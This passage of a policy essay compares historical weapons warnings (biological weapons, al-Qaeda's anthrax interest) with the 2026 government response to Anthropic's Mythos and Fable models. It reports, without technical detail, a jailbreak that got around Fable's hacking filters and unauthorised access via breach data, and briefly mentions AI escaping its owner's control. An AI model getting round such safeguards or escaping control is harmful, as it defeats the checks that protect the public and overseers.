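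On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without waiting for any other country to agree. The United States had a large programme, and sea trials had shown that its weapons could infect animals over great distances, so Nixon was not giving up something that had failed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been warning officials that such weapons were cheap, and that by developing them America was teaching poorer countries how to threaten it. Biological weapons added little to the nuclear weapons the country already had to deter an attack, and they were slow and depended on the weather. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had wanted a review of the programme, and protests over chemical weapons had made it an embarrassment. Nixon might well have cut it anyway, but Meselson's warning gave him a reason to renounce the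 weapons entirely.

The convention banning biological weapons, which opened for signature in April 1972, had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. The Soviet Union may have cheated partly because many of its officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has written that American double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. The warnings and the treaty therefore restrained the United States but not the Soviet Union. They probably also helped to stop most other countries from acquiring biological weapons, though many of those countries had never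 wanted them.

### Al-Qaeda and anthrax

The most direct testimony that a warning attracted someone is an al-Qaeda memo that Wall Street Journal reporters found on a computer in Kabul in late 2001. In the memo, written in April 1999, the group's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, said of biological and chemical weapons that "we became aware of them only when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to make. American officials had been voicing such concerns publicly. In November 1997, for example, Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could threaten a city.

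Zawahiri's account can't be complete. Al-Qaeda had tried to buy nuclear material in the early 1990s, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had made the idea of chemical attack famous by releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The group would probably have wanted weapons of mass destruction without Cohen's warnings. The warnings more likely steered it towards biological weapons and the mistaken belief that they were easy to make. Al-Qaeda set up a small laboratory in Afghanistan, but as far as anyone knows it had not obtained a deadly strain of anthrax by the time the American invasion ended the work. Officials had exaggerated how simple the weapon was, which made it more attractive to people who lacked the means to make a difficult one.

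### When warnings attract and when they restrain

In these cases, the warnings that led to weapons were claims that something was feasible, and often that it was cheap or easy. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a bomb would need pounds of uranium rather than tons, and Cohen used a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax an attack would take. Descriptions of how terrible a weapon would be seem to have mattered less, since novelists had been describing atomic war since 1914 without prompting any government to pursue it. This is fairly reassuring about AI, because anyone can try the leading models, so a developer's warning adds little to what officials can already learn about feasibility. Mythos is a partial exception, because Anthropic described what it could do without releasing it to the public.

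States showed restraint when a weapon was hard to aim and something else could do its job. Nixon's advisers saw biological weapons this way in 1969, but nobody in 1945 could say the same of the atomic bomb. AI as a whole looks more like the bomb, and governments are unlikely to renounce software that reads intelligence reports. But an AI that might escape its owner's control, the kind developers warn about most gravely, looks more like a biological weapon. Ding and Dafoe's formula leads to the same conclusion, because losing control of an AI would give no country an advantage.

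It also mattered who heard the warning, and when. Officials at war acted on a secret memorandum that named an enemy, but ignored the same scientists once the atomic project had a budget, a general in charge and results to show. Age alone does not make a programme permanent, since Nixon closed the biological weapons programme after more than 25 years, but by then the armed forces had little use for it. People who want restraint on AI therefore have a reason to speak early, even though early warnings are the most likely to tell a government something new.

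Above all, Nixon could risk being wrong about Moscow because the United States would still have its nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union cheated, as it later did. The loss from a rival building first, which the numerical example above puts at 10, was therefore close to zero for the United States in 1969. Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might let a country destroy its enemy's nuclear forces, so those forces would no longer protect a country that fell behind. A government that believes this can't risk holding back, however frightened it is of the technology. If so, restraint is hard mainly because of the claim that whoever gets AI first will be able to dominate everyone else, and much less because of the warning that AI is dangerous, though the same people often make both in the same essay.

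## The Mythos and Fable dispute of 2026

Reporters could follow Washington's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos models almost week by week because much of it took place in public posts, open letters and leaked correspondence, whereas historians needed decades to work out how governments had reacted to warnings about atomic and biological weapons.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and says it will not sell it to the public |
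| 2 June | President Trump sets up voluntary vetting of the most capable models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Senator Mark Warner says Mythos broke into classified systems |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
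| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |

### A model too capable to sell

Few officials could have tried Mythos Preview in April, so most had to rely on Anthropic's description. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

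Outsiders could check part of what Anthropic claimed. The software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. For many flaws that were still open, the company published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the flaw but lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic had the details in April. Unlike Simon and Newell, who had asked people to believe a ten-year forecast, Anthropic was describing work its model had already done.

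Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools, and it promised up to $100 million of free use. Participants would pay after that, and Anthropic hoped to sell models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block dangerous requests.

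In April, outsiders got around the restriction and accessed the model using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

### Testers, spies and a voluntary rule

In its April announcement, Anthropic said it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. By June, the intelligence agencies were interested in both. They had tested Mythos on government systems through Glasswing, and *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it for offensive operations as well. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency, which is part of the Defense Department. The department had declared the company a supply chain risk in March.

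Offensive use of Mythos would probably have followed even if Anthropic had briefed officials privately and made no public announcement. Anthropic was telling officials directly that Mythos would be useful for hacking, so the NSA did not have to infer this from a public warning. Anthropic's rules for military customers had also already allowed offensive cyber operations. The case is therefore probably not an attention hazard, even though a warning meant to help defenders was followed by offensive use.

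The public warning may have had more effect on policy. On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, and the NSA director to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could pick those partners together with officials. The order says the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing.

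Anthropic says that by the end of June it had worked for about ten weeks with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies as they developed this approach, which means the work began about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. But A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes months of reported debate within the administration before the order, so some officials may have been worried before April. The industry also weakened the order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from a lobbying firm, reports that an earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

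The order responds to a warning about hacking, and it mostly belongs to what Corry calls the politics of risk. It sets up tests and precautions, and much of the rest tells agencies to strengthen their own defences and share information about software flaws, which is close to what Anthropic had called for in April. But the tests are secret, and the person who decides which models are dangerous runs the spy agency with the most use for their hacking abilities. The first section also promises to enhance America's "global AI dominance".

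### How "in hours" grew

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system, Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, mainly smaller AI systems that detect and block hacking requests. Anthropic made these strict enough to refuse many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

Two days later, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a Senate committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Warner also said "thank God it was Anthropic" and used the story to argue for mandatory independent testing of new models, as the blogger Virtual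 Uncle pointed out.

Social media posts falsely presented the remark as breaking news that the NSA had confirmed a breach. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that the only source was a senator recounting a private briefing. The outlet had earlier claimed in a headline that Mythos had "cracked" almost all US classified systems.

On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account. The official said that the agencies had been testing their own systems and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. In the part of the story that SecurityWeek carried, the official said this did not mean Mythos had been able to exploit them in that time. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that nobody had claimed that any real system was compromised.

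The correction is more believable than the viral version, but it relies on one anonymous person, who had a reason to play down weaknesses in classified networks. Warner had a reason to make those weaknesses sound alarming, and Rudd's exact words are not public. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Warner's version was not absurd, since in April Mythos had worked out on its own how to exploit several of the flaws it found.

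A general told a senator about a test, the senator told a committee, and people online then claimed that a spy agency had admitted a disaster. No developer made this strongest version of the claim. Each speaker seemed to have less reason to exaggerate than a company does, which probably made the claim more convincing. Studies that collect only developers' statements would miss this part of the process.

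### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

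The legal basis was weak in several places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it barred people of every foreign nationality and never said which military uses it had in mind. It is also doubtful that letting someone type questions to a model counts as exporting it, because the user receives only answers, not the model itself.

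The essay suggests that the government would probably argue that foreign laboratories could copy Fable by distillation, so access might amount to handing over the technology. Anthropic had often warned that Chinese companies do this, so the best legal argument for shutting down its product may have come from its own warnings. The essay still finds the argument a stretch. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

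The order also hurt US allies. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that it surprised the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, and that their agencies and banks lost access without warning. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as well.

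### Why the government acted

Sacks gave the administration's account on X the next day, and Tom's Hardware summarized it. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and by Sacks's account the government acted "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a company that calls its model a cyberweapon cannot then call a gap in the model's safeguards minor.

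This is a fair point about consistency. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April because of its capabilities, and Fable was a model of the same class behind filters. If the filters failed completely, the public would have capabilities that Anthropic had said should not be public. The April announcement never called the model a weapon, but it said that the consequences for national security could be severe and that officials were discussing the model's offensive uses.

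Anthropic replied that this bypass fell far short of unlocking Mythos. It said the technique had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company called the order, which came in a secret letter, a misunderstanding and said the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness of this kind, no company could release anything. Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and open process.

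The two accounts differ in tone but agree that someone found a bypass, that officials wanted Fable fixed or withdrawn, and that Anthropic left it on sale because it thought the problem small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the report came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and had little to gain from a shutdown. Anthropic blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases within about two weeks, so the request for a fix was feasible. It is less clear why officials could not have waited those two weeks, given how little the bypass had revealed.

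More than a hundred security specialists thought the order was a mistake. In *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, Stamos and colleagues (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good", and said that many of them used other models for this work every day. They argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing, and that any regulation should rest on scientific tests and go through a democratic rule-making process. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including those of the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a former chief responsible AI officer of the NSA.

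The signatories know the work better than almost anyone, but many of them also sell security services that depend on these models. SC Media quoted critics of the letter who raised other problems. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, complained that some signatories had earlier described Mythos as a threat. Zack Korman, who cofounded an AI security company, said the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders could not get Mythos anyway. The signatories also warned that Chinese models were only months behind and that the order had put America's lead at risk. They used this argument against government intervention, although it usually leads to more of it.

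Other explanations have less evidence. The news site Semafor reported that the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would explain why the order targeted foreigners, since barring them would not fix a safeguard that Americans could also bypass. But Anthropic said that officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the bypass, and Commerce may have used export law because it was the quickest power available. DW described the order as an escalation of the quarrel over military use of Claude, but Sacks denied any connection. The quarrel would explain why officials were unwilling to wait, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the order, and the administration lifted the controls while it was still fighting the company in two courts.

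### How Fable came back

Commerce first let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Lutnick wrote to the company that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). The department removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), a wider aim than closing one gap in a safeguard.

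Anthropic's repair made Fable flag more harmless requests during routine programming. The company also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It promised to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses, set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research, and form teams to work on the government's priorities. Anthropic says that some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation.

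These commitments cover much of what the executive order had invited developers to do voluntarily four weeks earlier. Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing on 2 June, but by 30 June the company with the most talked-about model had promised extensive early access after losing its main product for eighteen days. Other developers could reasonably doubt that the scheme was fully voluntary. The state gained computing power and early access to new models without buying anything.

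In October Anthropic opened a three-level programme that lets qualifying security professionals use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Within six months of the warning, the company was offering a much wider group of vetted users the kind of model it had withheld in April.

### December: the government hears first

On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. It said that discoveries by American AI companies posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office jointly said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could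 not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true, since a flaw might endanger secret government files over several years without endangering ordinary bank accounts this week, but few people outside the government could tell whether the agencies meant this.

Some of the confusion had begun on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the newer, post-quantum codes. Independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of rumours and mixed messages in which Bitcoin plunged and security companies' shares soared. By the end of the week, a US official told them that people did not need to hoard food.

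On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected codes and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies' own switch to the new standards had been several years away, and they moved it up to the first half of 2027.

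The two companies had good reasons for this order of events. Someone who finds a flaw normally warns those who can fix it before telling the world. These weaknesses are in mathematics that nobody can patch, so people have to replace the codes, which takes years. The companies also faced an attention hazard that Anthropic had mostly avoided in April, when it could publish details of flaws that others had repaired. Rival mathematicians who hear that a weakness exists learn that it is worth searching for, and if they also hear that the newer standards are safe, they can limit their search to the older ones. The companies argued that slowing research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things, and pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

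The drawback is that the public has to take the claim on trust. The Rupture Brief, a small newsletter, worried that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and a weakness in widely used cryptography could help it do both until everyone has switched to a replacement. Nothing public suggests that the NSA is using these weaknesses, and its announcement urged Americans to protect themselves. Officials who wanted to keep the flaws for spying would have had a reason to say nothing.

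The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, welcomed the companies' cooperation as essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". His statement presented the arrangement as a partnership, with no letter from the Commerce Department.

### Was it the warning or the model?

The timing of events in 2026 is some evidence that Anthropic's warning alone did not make the state want control. The warning was loudest in April, and for two months officials talked, tested the model and wrote a voluntary scheme. They restricted the models only after Anthropic had released one to hundreds of millions of people and Amazon had reported a bypass. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic was already keeping Mythos from the public during those months and officials had little left to restrict.

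Anthropic gave the task in the Amazon report to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and several others could find the same flaws as Fable, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. The Commerce Department did not take any of the eight off the market. The abilities that the bypass revealed therefore cannot by themselves explain the order, because other models on the market had them too.

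Anthropic ran this test itself while it was trying to get its product back. The security specialists also wrote that other models could reproduce the result, but they described this as their "understanding", so they may have been passing on what they had heard. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined Fable's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That supports the company's position on the filters but does not show whether other models were equally capable.

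The comparison also covers only one small task. Anthropic still maintained at the end of June that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and officials may have worried about what a larger bypass would release. The intelligence agencies had seen Mythos at work and may not have considered GPT-5.5 similarly strong, even though it could do everything in the Amazon report. Officials could not have recalled Kimi K2.7 in any case, since it came from a Chinese company. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* notes that another Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests just as the ban ended, which makes it doubtful that controlling one American company's product could have protected anybody for long.

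Anthropic differed from OpenAI in several ways at once. It had warned more loudly, it had a stronger model by its own account, it was suing the Pentagon, and Amazon had sent officials a report about Anthropic's product but not OpenAI's. Comparing the two companies cannot separate the effects of these differences. A better comparison would need a developer that had a model as strong as Mythos but had raised no alarm and had no dispute with the government.

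Sacks's post is the most direct evidence that the warning mattered, because his argument relied on it. He argued that the bypass was serious because it gave access to a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic itself had told Washington how dangerous the model was. In *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Stan (2026) similarly thought that no other AI company's warnings had been turned against it so brutally. But eight months earlier Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. He may have changed his mind after seeing what Mythos could do, or he may have quoted the company against itself without ever believing its warning. In the second case, the warning would have justified the order without causing it.

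The cryptography case allows a slightly cleaner comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI separately made the same kind of discovery and reported it to the same government. Anthropic had been much more alarming in public than OpenAI and was still fighting the Pentagon in court, but officials treated the two companies alike in their public statements. Once the government had the finding, a company's reputation for alarm seems to have made little difference to the government's reaction. The comparison is imperfect because the companies had by then agreed on a White House accord and chose to speak jointly, and because nobody had released a product that officials might want to recall.
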